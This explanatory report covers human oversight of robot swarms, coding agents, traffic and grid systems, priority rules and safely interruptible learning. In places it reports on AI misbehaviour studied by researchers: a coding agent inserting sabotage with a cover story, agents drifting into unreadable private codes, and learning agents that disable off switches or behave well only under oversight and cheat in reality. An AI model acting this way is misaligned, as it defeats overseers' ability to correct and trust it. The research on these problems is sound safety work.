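Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so they knew how it behaved far better than a newly trained operator would. They also had help from people who swapped batteries, watched for safety and passed on messages, and from a team leader who gave instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that divided the work among five roles. Its commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm, and separate people served as swarm operator and swarm health engineer.

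Fan-out can shrink quickly, as one commander's account of the exercise shows. The software that assigned robots to tasks did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones. At one point the commander had orders to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off unexpectedly could have injured people in the launch area. The commander therefore had to pick drones by hand and described feeling "red lined". In terms of the earlier calculation, each agent needed more attention because the commander could no longer trust the assignment software, even though the agents were no slower and no less able to work alone.

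### Adding a second operator

An obvious way to relieve an overloaded person is to add a second one. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, both commanders worked at once, one responsible for the west side of the team's area and the other for the east. The team had 190 real and simulated robots available, its largest number, and sent out 110 of them. The researchers measured only one commander's workload. It never reached the overload threshold, but network faults kept many robots idle.

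Sharing the group of robots made it harder to follow who was doing what. Neither commander could see an order the other was preparing until the system had issued it. The log did not record which commander gave each order, so nobody could work this out afterwards. Near the end, both were sending robots to the east side and had to coordinate by talking.

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, studied how a display can help with this. Eighteen students worked in pairs, each with a tablet. Every pair had nine real robots and eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area. They played four times with different displays:

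- no information from the robots
- labels and arrows drawn on the robots themselves, in the centre of the view
- panels at the edge of the screen, with the state of all robots and objects and a log of the partner's latest commands
- both the labels and the panels

The students preferred the combination, and it ranked highest for following a partner's intentions and actions. The labels alone ranked highest for understanding what the robots were doing. Game scores did not differ significantly, even between the combination and no information. The students improved with practice over the four games, which may have hidden an effect, and nine pairs are too few to detect a modest one. The students could also see the robots in front of them, whereas operators of a power grid can't see the agents they oversee.

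When two people commanded the same robot, it followed whichever command arrived last, so one operator could stop a robot and the other could restart it a moment later without knowing about the stop. The panels let a person mark an object as taken, but this helps only if the partner looks at the panel. A control room with several operators needs a rule for whose override takes precedence and a display that shows which overrides are in force.

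### Agents that write faster than people read

Teams of language-model agents leave a written record of what they do, but they produce it faster than an operator can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, and three agents together write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

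Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five Microsoft developers who build teams of agents. The developers complained that errors were hard to find in long conversations. They also could not step in during a run, and had to start again from the beginning to test each change. Tasks often went well for a few steps and then got stuck, and the developers wanted to return to the last good point and try something else.

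The researchers built a tool for this called AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each message. The user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there, while the tool keeps the old conversation for comparison. This lets the user test what caused a failure. If an agent fails after a vague instruction and succeeds after a precise one, the vague instruction was probably at fault, although one success may be luck because language models' output varies from run to run.

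Fourteen people tried the tool on a team of five agents that had given wrong answers to questions requiring web research. In one question, the agents had to find the 1977 New York Yankees player with the most walks and report his number of at-bats. The two conversations had 71 and 90 messages. Reading them would take 27 and 30 minutes at 238 words per minute, the average reading speed that Long and colleagues use.

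Six of the participants had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each of two conversations. They used AGDebugger for one and a version without resets for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, although five preferred AGDebugger. In each conversation, they read for about ten minutes before trying an edit.

The other eight received a list of the errors that the first group had found, and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. The researchers had chosen questions that this team of agents consistently got wrong, and today's agents are much more capable, so the success rate has little bearing on current systems. But six of the eight could not correct the agents even though they knew what had gone wrong, so identifying a problem may not be enough for an operator to override agents effectively.

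Resets are also less useful outside software. AGDebugger can return a browsing agent to the web page it was on, but not to the exact state of that page. Nobody can return a power grid or a road junction to the state it was in five minutes ago, so infrastructure operators could test their edits only in a simulator.

### More work done, no more control

The developers in AGDebugger's study examined one failed run at their own pace, but many developers now supervise several agents while the agents are running. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who do this regularly and found that three was the most common number of agents to supervise at once. These developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and forgot which window belonged to which task.

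ParallelPilot, the tool they built in response, helps a developer plan which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers used it for one small software project and worked without it on another, with six tasks and 20 minutes for each project.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
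| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Some of the improvement may come from the short training video on planning and supervising that participants watched only before using the tool. More importantly, the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or significantly more successful when they stepped in to redirect an agent. The test also left out much of the work of checking, since nobody had to review the code or merge it into a shared version. The tool made it easier to keep several agents busy, and developers said they would take on more of them. A company that counted only completed tasks would see a clear success, but there was no evidence that developers could correct the agents any better.

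Interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) suggest how people cope with this. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits before an agent started, agreed a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent has done anything, and this is when one person's attention can cover the most agents, because a rule against deleting databases takes the same effort for fifty agents as for one.

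Agent-written code was difficult to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and they describe the oversight they saw as efficient rather than perfect. Most of the 17 participants worked at the same large company as the researchers, and all used agents often. People with less experience probably find overseeing agents harder.

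### Too much to check, or nothing a person can read

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), names two ways human supervision of groups of agents can fail. In oversight saturation, the operator could judge each item correctly but has too many to judge in time to intervene. In oversight illegibility, more time would not help, because communication between agents can drift beyond what people can understand.

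Giving an operator a recorded incident and as much time as necessary can show which problem a control room has. If the operator then reaches the right conclusion, saturation caused the live failure. More staff, slower agents or fewer requests for approval relieve saturation but don't make a private code between agents any easier to read. Translating or explaining each message might make the code readable, but it gives the operator more to read.

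Saturation impairs oversight of joint behaviour more than oversight of single agents. An operator who reads a random tenth of all messages has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a fault that a single message reveals. If finding the fault requires comparing two particular messages from different agents, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and with three messages to 0.1 per cent. Reading every message from a few agents would also miss the fault if part of the pattern is in a conversation that nobody reads. Software that compares messages across agents could search for such patterns if someone has an idea of what to look for.

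Saturation is also easy to overlook, because an operator who approves everything looks efficient. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for missing the sabotage was that developers had barely reviewed the code. In other cases, they had read and understood the agent's explanation, but it was a plausible cover story, so the failure was due to neither saturation nor illegibility.

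### What carries over to a control room

None of these experiments recruited control-room staff. Professional operators know their network and train for emergencies, so they may well do better than students with a tablet. But they can also have too little to do, and Adams and colleagues note that people tend to perform worse with too little work as well as with too much. Their field exercise at Fort Campbell recorded no underload, but shifts there lasted at most three and a half hours and something was always going wrong. A person supervising reliable agents on a power grid might have nothing to correct for weeks and then face many problems within a minute. Short, busy experiments can't show how well people stay alert through such long quiet periods.

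The outage agents at the California grid operator show how saturation depends on what reaches the human reviewer. Analysts need 40 hours for a day's requests, or about five minutes per request. If the agents flagged one request in ten for a full human check, a reviewer would need about four hours a day. If they flagged half, the checks would take twenty hours, and reviewers would be under pressure to skim. Flagging fewer requests saves time, but a reviewer who looks only at flagged requests will never find a dangerous one that the agents passed. Reviewers could estimate how many the agents miss by also checking a random sample of the unflagged requests. Checking 20 a day would take less than two hours.

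More attention helps only where the operator has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: one organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may deploy agents under shared rules, or agents may meet on open networks with no central authority. Waymo's fleet is the first case. PJM and the data centres are closer to the second, so PJM could not have changed the sites' settings even with a perfect display of them.

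### What European law asks of the overseer

Dhanorkar and colleagues object that laws and guidelines assume human oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. The European Union's AI Act is their leading example. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The supplier has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

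- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The organisation that uses the system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's original 2024 text applies these duties to the infrastructure systems on its high-risk list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check for amendments before relying on the original date.

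Article 14's list matches the steps of an override fairly well, but it contains no measure of success. It doesn't specify how many agents one person may supervise, or how many questions about them that person should be able to answer. A supplier could provide a stop button and a clear manual for every agent and still leave one operator supervising fifty agents. The experiments suggest a more demanding test, in which operators in a simulated incident must say what the group is doing, what it will do next and which agent they would override.

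Article 14 also refers to a single AI system. If a city buys control of ten traffic signals as one product, the supplier has to make their joint behaviour understandable. If it buys them from ten suppliers, each has to make only its own signal understandable, and there may be no supplier responsible for explaining a jam between two junctions. Other parts of the Act narrow this gap a little. Suppliers have to document how their system interacts with other AI systems, where that applies, and make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from those interactions. But these duties cover the group only from the standpoint of each individual system, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to oversee the whole.

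The dip counters in Virginia would probably not be subject to these duties even if they were in Europe. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a counter that disconnects a building at the third dip is such a system. A trained agent doing the same job could fall under Article 14 if it counted as a safety component of the electricity supply. Its overseer would then need to understand that one agent, but the loss in Virginia came from about sixty sites acting together.

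## Objectives whose priority depends on circumstances

Operators who can't follow every agent can settle some overrides in advance by giving each agent a rule for which objective takes priority in which circumstances. A more urgent objective then takes priority over the standing one for as long as it applies, and the standing objective regains priority afterwards without anyone having to send a command.

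### A weight or a strict order

Suppose an ambulance is approaching signal 4 on the main road while 30 cars wait on the side street. If the signal turns the main road green at once, each of those cars waits another 20 seconds, a total of 600 car-seconds. If it lets the side street go first, the ambulance loses 10 seconds.

A weighted sum combines the two delays into one number to minimise, car delay + w × ambulance delay. With w = 50, holding up the ambulance gives a total of 50 × 10 = 500, less than the 600 for letting it through, so the ambulance waits. The two totals are equal at w = 60. A weight of 100 would let this ambulance through, but it would stop the next one if letting it through delayed the side street by 1,200 car-seconds. However high the weight, a long enough delay to cars can still make the ambulance wait.

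A strict order prevents this. Researchers call such an order lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. With ambulance delay ranked first, signal 4 compares an ambulance delay of 0 seconds with one of 10 and gives the ambulance a green light, however much that delays the cars. Car delay still decides between settings that delay the ambulance equally, and it alone determines the setting when no ambulance is near.

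But a strict order would also hold up 500 cars to save the ambulance a tenth of a second. When the first objective can vary by tiny amounts, exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice. Allowing some slack, as a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues does, is a partial remedy. For example, signal 4 could choose the setting with the least car delay among those that delay the ambulance by at most 2 seconds. If six signals in a row each delayed the ambulance by 2 seconds, the total delay would be 12 seconds, so an engineer has to set the allowance for the whole route.

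Weights are the better choice when people would trade one objective against the other, but the right weights may be hard to find or may keep changing. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that must limit both travel times and pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planners can compute a set of policies beforehand that includes the best one for any price, then choose once they know the price. They can also show people the finished policies instead of asking for weights. A city council would probably find it easier to choose among five signal plans with known delays than to decide how many seconds of delay to cars are worth one second of delay to an ambulance.

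### A different order in each context

The ranking itself may need to change with the circumstances. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give a mathematical model for this, the contextual lexicographic Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The new model has these parts:

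- S and A are the sets of states and actions, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. These probabilities are the same in every context.
- o = {o₁, …, oₙ} is the set of objectives, one of which is to reach a goal. **R** is the space of possible reward lists, with one reward for each objective.
- C = {c₁, …, cₘ} is the set of contexts, such as "urban area", "highway" and "construction zone".
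- **w** is the set of orders in use, and the function f_w assigns one of them to each context.
- f_R assigns each context its own reward functions, so the same objective can have different scores in different contexts.
- Z assigns every state to exactly one context.
- Ω is an order among the contexts. If a state fits several contexts, Z chooses the one that ranks highest in Ω.

Rustagi and colleagues illustrate the model with a car that has to save time, keep pedestrians safe and avoid uneven surfaces. Saving time comes first on the highway, and pedestrian safety comes first in urban areas. In a construction zone, avoiding uneven surfaces comes first, then pedestrian safety, then saving time. This order is debatable because people work on foot there, and the algorithm would follow it without warning. The researchers acknowledge that setting such priorities is partly subjective and has ethical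 consequences.

The planner first computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere. It finds the actions that are best for the first objective, then chooses among those by the second objective, and so on down the list. It then combines the policies so that in each state, the agent takes the action given by the policy for that state's context.

### When two contexts send a robot in circles

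The combined policy can fail even if each separate policy is sound. In one test environment, a warehouse robot should deliver packages quickly, avoid slippery tiles, and keep out of narrow corridors where people work. Speed takes priority in normal areas, but avoiding the workers matters more in the corridors.

Suppose the robot stands at the entrance to a corridor three squares long, with the delivery point at the far end, which it can also reach by a long detour. The policy for normal areas sends the robot into the corridor because that is faster. On the first corridor square, the policy for worker zones takes over. Going on would take the robot through two more corridor squares, while the detour would take it through none, so it goes back. At the entrance the normal policy applies again, and the robot shuttles between the two squares forever.

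To find such loops, the planner gives the goal a value of 1 and works backwards through the combined policy, multiplying by a discount at each step. With a discount of 0.9, the last corridor square has a value of 0.9 and the middle one 0.81. The entrance and the first corridor square lead only to each other, so their value stays at 0. Rustagi and colleagues define a conflict as a zero probability of reaching the goal from some state.

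The repair begins with the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict. In the warehouse, slippery areas rank above normal areas, and normal areas rank above worker zones. The planner therefore keeps the action at the entrance and recomputes the policy for worker zones. Turning back would now make the robot enter the corridor repeatedly, so going straight through disturbs the workers least. If worker zones ranked above normal areas, the planner would keep turning back as the policy there and change the action at the entrance, so the robot would take the detour. The order of contexts determines which policy the planner changes, so designers need to choose it as carefully as the order of objectives.

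If a conflict remains, the planner adds the next higher context to the group and recomputes the whole group from the highest rank down. In the last round, the group includes every context. Rustagi and colleagues prove that the procedure finds a policy without conflicts if one exists. If none exists, the published procedure still returns its last attempt, so a designer should check for conflicts once more at the end.

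The definition of a conflict also limits which overrides the model can express. The goal must be reachable from every state, so a context in which the robot stops permanently would count as a conflict, and the planner might rewrite it. A designer could avoid this by including some chance that the stop ends. The model suits overrides that lower an objective's priority better than those that halt the agent.

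### Results with known and learned contexts

Rustagi and colleagues tested the planner in the warehouse, with a taxi, and with an underwater robot that collects samples near coral. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each environment.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier strict-order planner, one context after another | 39% | 28% | 89% |
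| Neural network with weights that vary by state | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| New planner without repair | 88% | 83% | 95% |
| New planner with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New planner with repair, contexts learned from examples | 97% | 96% | 63% |

The neural network sometimes did better on a single objective. But when the new planner was given the contexts, its lowest score on any objective was higher than the other methods' lowest scores in all three environments. The researchers also ran five trials with a small wheeled robot in an indoor copy of the warehouse. With the repair step, the robot scored 0.90 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for sparing workers. Without it, the robot never reached the goal.

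For the last row of the table, the planner had to infer which context applied where, using ten demonstrations by a simulated expert who knew the right answer. It estimated the probability of context c in state s as

Pr(c | s, r, τ) ∝ Σₐ Pr(r | s, a, c) × Pr(a | s, c, τ) × Pr(c | τ),

where r is the list of rewards, τ the set of demonstrations, and the sum runs over all actions a. The first two factors are either 0 or 1. A context survives only if it would produce the observed rewards and if its own policy would take the expert's action. The last factor is the context's probability before this evidence. If two contexts remain equally likely, the higher-ranked one wins. A demonstration cannot separate two contexts that recommend the same action and give the same rewards.

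In the taxi environment, the planner with learned contexts reached the goal only 63 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Its policies still passed the conflict check, which tests only whether the agent has a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, so a policy based on the wrong contexts can pass. Rustagi and colleagues expect more demonstrations to help.

### When a single reward number is not enough

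A designer might hope to avoid all this with one well-chosen reward number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which no such number exists. They start from a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. A single number can represent the preferences if they meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: any two gambles can be compared.
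2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third gamble into A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

In 1954 Hausner showed that without continuity, preferences still have a numerical form, but it is a list of numbers compared in strict order. The theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition they call Safety First, which makes the list exactly two numbers long. It assumes an unsafe outcome o† so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any benefit:

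εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q, for every ε > 0 and all safe gambles p and q.

Suppose a driverless car's reward is 100 for a fast trip, 99 for a slower one and −1,000,000 for hitting a road worker. If the fast trip carries a risk ε of hitting someone, its expected reward is 100 − 1,000,100ε. This is more than 99 when ε is below about one in a million, so the car then takes the fast trip. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. In the two-number version, a safe outcome is worth (0, reward) and hitting someone is worth (−1, 0). The slower trip is then worth (0, 99) and the fast one (−ε, about 100). The car compares the first numbers first, so it takes the slower trip whenever ε is above zero.

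For a sequence of events, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. If event e happens now and the run τ follows, and e does not end the run, the value of the whole is

u(e, τ) = (u₁(τ), [1 + u₁(τ)] r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)),

where r(e) is the reward for e and γ(e) the multiplier on later rewards. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, so a reward now counts for less if disaster is likely to follow.

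Another common approach is to maximise reward while keeping risk under a limit. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random, and it can depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict orders have neither drawback, but their proof requires every entry in the list to be discounted over time. The safety entry in the two-number model is not discounted, so that model needs a further argument.

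Taken literally, Safety First is too strict for most infrastructure. Driving always carries some risk, so a car that ranked safety this way would never leave the depot if staying there were even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict orders suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. They add that a single number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. If the car delay at signal 4 never exceeds 6,000 car-seconds and the signal measures ambulance delay in whole seconds, a weight of 6,001 leads to the same choices as the strict order. The choices can differ once the signal has to weigh probabilities, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying the ambulance by a second then counts for only about 6 car-seconds.

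### Rules in California and Germany

Some laws already lower the priority of a machine's standing objective for a limited time. In California, emergency officials can send a company that operates a driverless fleet an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place that the cars must leave or avoid. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) has given the company two minutes to pass the instruction on to its fleet. The same section requires the company to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds and to be able to immobilise or move a car for them.

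The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, not to the cars' departure. An early draft of the rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2025) would have prohibited driverless cars in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department changed the definition so that the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The company can still lose its permit if its cars violate the restriction, according to a department statement in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

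The change also affects how the override ends. Under the draft, cars would have stayed away until somebody remembered to let them back in. In the final text, the message sets a duration, which officials can extend. If a fire outlasts that duration and nobody sends an extension, the cars return to their ordinary objective while the street is still dangerous.

Germany applies a similar idea to electricity. Section 14a of its Energy Industry Act, and the detailed rules the Federal Network Agency issued in November 2023, cover heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts (kW). When a local grid is at risk of overload, its operator may limit the power these devices draw, but must leave each at least 4.2 kW, or 40 per cent of rated power for large heat pumps and air conditioners. The limit doesn't affect lights, cookers or other household equipment.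 In return, owners pay lower grid fees, and the operator cannot refuse to connect a new device for lack of capacity.

The German rule in effect sets a strict order of priority, with the guaranteed minimum first, protecting the grid second, and the rest of the customer's demand last. A car on a reduced charger still gains 8.4 kilowatt-hours in two hours, enough for about 45 kilometres, so charging, the standing objective, continues at a lower rate. But the minimum limits what the override can achieve. If 100 chargers on one 400 kW transformer all ran at 4.2 kW, they would draw 420 kW, and the operator would need some other way to prevent the overload.

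A household with several devices can have one limit for all of them and let an energy manager divide the power. Two devices then have a combined minimum of 7.56 kW. The grid operator doesn't need to know whether the family prefers a warm house or a full car battery, because the agent in the house can apply the family's priorities.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In California and Germany, a person declares the special context or a grid measurement triggers it. A driverless car often has to recognise it from what its sensors detect. In November 2026, California's DMV decided that Waymo's cars weren't doing this reliably on the state's freeways and barred them from those roads from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited the cars for repeatedly entering active construction zones.

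According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the first of the two incidents behind the order happened on 5 November, when three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It briefly used the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

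Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them and recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and cited an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. Eleven incidents without a collision are consistent with that figure, but they happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. It had recalled 3,871 cars in June for driving into freeway construction zones and had begun updating their software on 16 June.

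The June recall notice describes two ways a priority rule can fail. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes it as blaming the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone. In the contextual model, the first failure is an error in ranking the objectives, while the second is an error in identifying the context. They need different repairs, because a better ranking won't help if the software mistakes a construction zone for open road. News reports of the November incidents don't say which failure was responsible.

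Waymo's software may not use explicit rankings, but the highway example by Rustagi and colleagues shows what could happen if a car misidentified its context. The car in their example puts travel time first on a highway because highways normally have no pedestrians. If it mistook a closed lane for an ordinary one, it would drive past road workers with travel time as its top priority.

For now, the remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways altogether. The cars sometimes missed a closed lane, but they can look up on a map whether a road is a freeway. Relying on the map is much more reliable, but it prevents every trip on an open freeway. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

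### Deciding which context applies

A strict order works especially badly when the context is uncertain. Suppose signal 4 detects a sound that has a 1 per cent chance of being a siren. If the signal ranks expected ambulance delay first, even that small chance takes priority over every waiting car, and the signal behaves as if ambulances were always coming. The contextual model avoids this by assigning each state to a single context, but in practice somebody then has to choose how much evidence is enough to switch contexts.

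The choice brings back the trade-off that the strict order was meant to settle. A detector that checks for ambulances every five seconds makes 17,280 checks a day. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the signal needlessly stops side-street traffic about 17 times a day, perhaps more often than it does for real ambulances. A higher threshold would cause fewer needless stops but miss some ambulances.

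An agent also has to recognise when a context has ended. Waymo issued a second recall in November after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. The officer was presumably still in charge of the junction, so a car that works out its context only from what it can currently see would return to its normal objective too soon. It could instead wait for clear evidence that the officer has finished, but it might then keep waiting after the officer has left. Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a bus and set off again before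 it had switched off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

A group of agents can fail to agree even when each one is fairly reliable. If signals 2 to 7 each detect an approaching ambulance 98 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all six detect it only 89 per cent of the time. About one ambulance in nine therefore meets at least one signal that still prioritises reducing car delay. This can be worse than having no priority rule. If signal 3 detects the ambulance and signal 4 does not, signal 3 releases a group of cars that stop at signal 4's red light, and the ambulance gets stuck behind them.

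The signals could share one detector and broadcast its result. They would all switch together 98 per cent of the time, but a single false alarm would stop the side streets at six junctions instead of one. They would also depend on a communication link, so each signal would need a default for when the link fails. A German grid operator's limit works much like this broadcast. Every device that receives it gets the same context, so a faulty measurement affects all of them.

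Agents with different owners may interpret the same message differently. California's law lets an official identify the emergency by a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. Two companies that receive "Market Street and Fifth Street" could draw areas of different sizes around the intersection, so one fleet might keep driving through a street that the other has left clear for fire engines. A standard digital boundary would remove that ambiguity, but an official in a hurry can more easily name an intersection than draw a polygon.

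Even if all the agents agree on the context, their policies can together form a loop that no single policy contains. The conflict check by Rustagi and colleagues covers one agent, and in the worst case its running time grows with the square of the number of states. Ten signals that each distinguish eight traffic conditions have about a billion joint states, so checking them together could take on the order of 10^18 steps.

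## Learning that is not distorted by interruptions

A priority rule sets in advance how an agent handles an override, but operators also override agents that are still learning. Such an agent learns from the override as well as from its ordinary work. If overrides reduce its reward, training strengthens any behaviour that makes overrides rarer.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk to the door, outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. This happens even if the robot has no concept of an off switch. Its owner only wanted to keep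 it dry, but the interruptions changed the task it was learning.

### What counts as safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Their model has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, gives the probability that the present situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when somebody has pressed the red button and 0 otherwise.
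- The interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff.
- The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys once the initiation function calls for an interruption.

An agent whose ordinary policy is π takes action a with probability θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a). Suppose the interruption policy always chooses red, and an operator presses the button for a signal that would otherwise choose green 80 per cent of the time. With θ = 0.9, the signal still turns green 8 per cent of the time.

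The button works only some of the time at first, because an agent that always obeys in some situation never finds out what its other actions there would do. θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c makes it obey reliably sooner but explore more slowly. Few operators would accept such a button on real equipment, so this stage of learning probably belongs in a simulator.

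An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is a schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the policy it learns becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. In other words, it should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This definition covers only what the agent learns, and θ determines how reliably it obeys interruptions.

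### The action that enters the update

Q-learning meets this definition if the agent explores enough. In the earlier example, the Q-learning update raised a signal's estimate for "main road green" from −40 to −39.2, and the best action in the next situation was worth −30. If an operator interrupts at that point and forces an action worth −60, the update stays the same, because it uses the value of the best next action whether or not the agent takes it.

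A similar rule, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Its target is −5 + 0.9 × (−60) = −59, so the estimate falls to −41.9. After many such updates, "main road green" has a poor estimate simply because interruptions tend to follow it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible with an example in which each step halves the value of later rewards. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one place, worth 1.8 in total, or 1 per step by moving to a second place, worth 2. In the second place, an operator can force an action that earns nothing. If the agent obeys at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the place where it could be interrupted. Changing Sarsa to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, fixes this.

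Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the theory with small neural networks. An agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it until the run ends after 100 steps. A detour over a button disables the freezing. The direct route scores 42 if nothing happens, but about −29 on average, while the detour always scores 38. (This grid is separate from the off-switch game, a model of when an agent has reason to defer to a person.)

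A2C, a method that adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, did not, but only because the researchers had changed their code to record the action that the interruption forced instead of the one the network had proposed. A traffic-signal system would also need to record the forced action. If an operator holds signal 4 at red but the log records the green that the agent chose, the agent learns that green doesn't clear the queue.

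### Ignoring the operator also means ignoring damage

Researchers first explained these results by distinguishing off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, from on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't predict the outcome, because the repaired version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. The outcome depends on whether the method estimates future value from the actions the agent would choose or from what happens after someone has changed those actions.

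They compared four methods on the off-switch grid and two other tasks. In the first of these tasks, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are random afterwards. The second tests oversight by letting the agent choose to work in a simulation or in reality, each of which has a flaw it can exploit for extra reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy cheats there.

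| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats in both places, is stopped |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats in both places, is stopped |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves in the simulation, cheats in reality |

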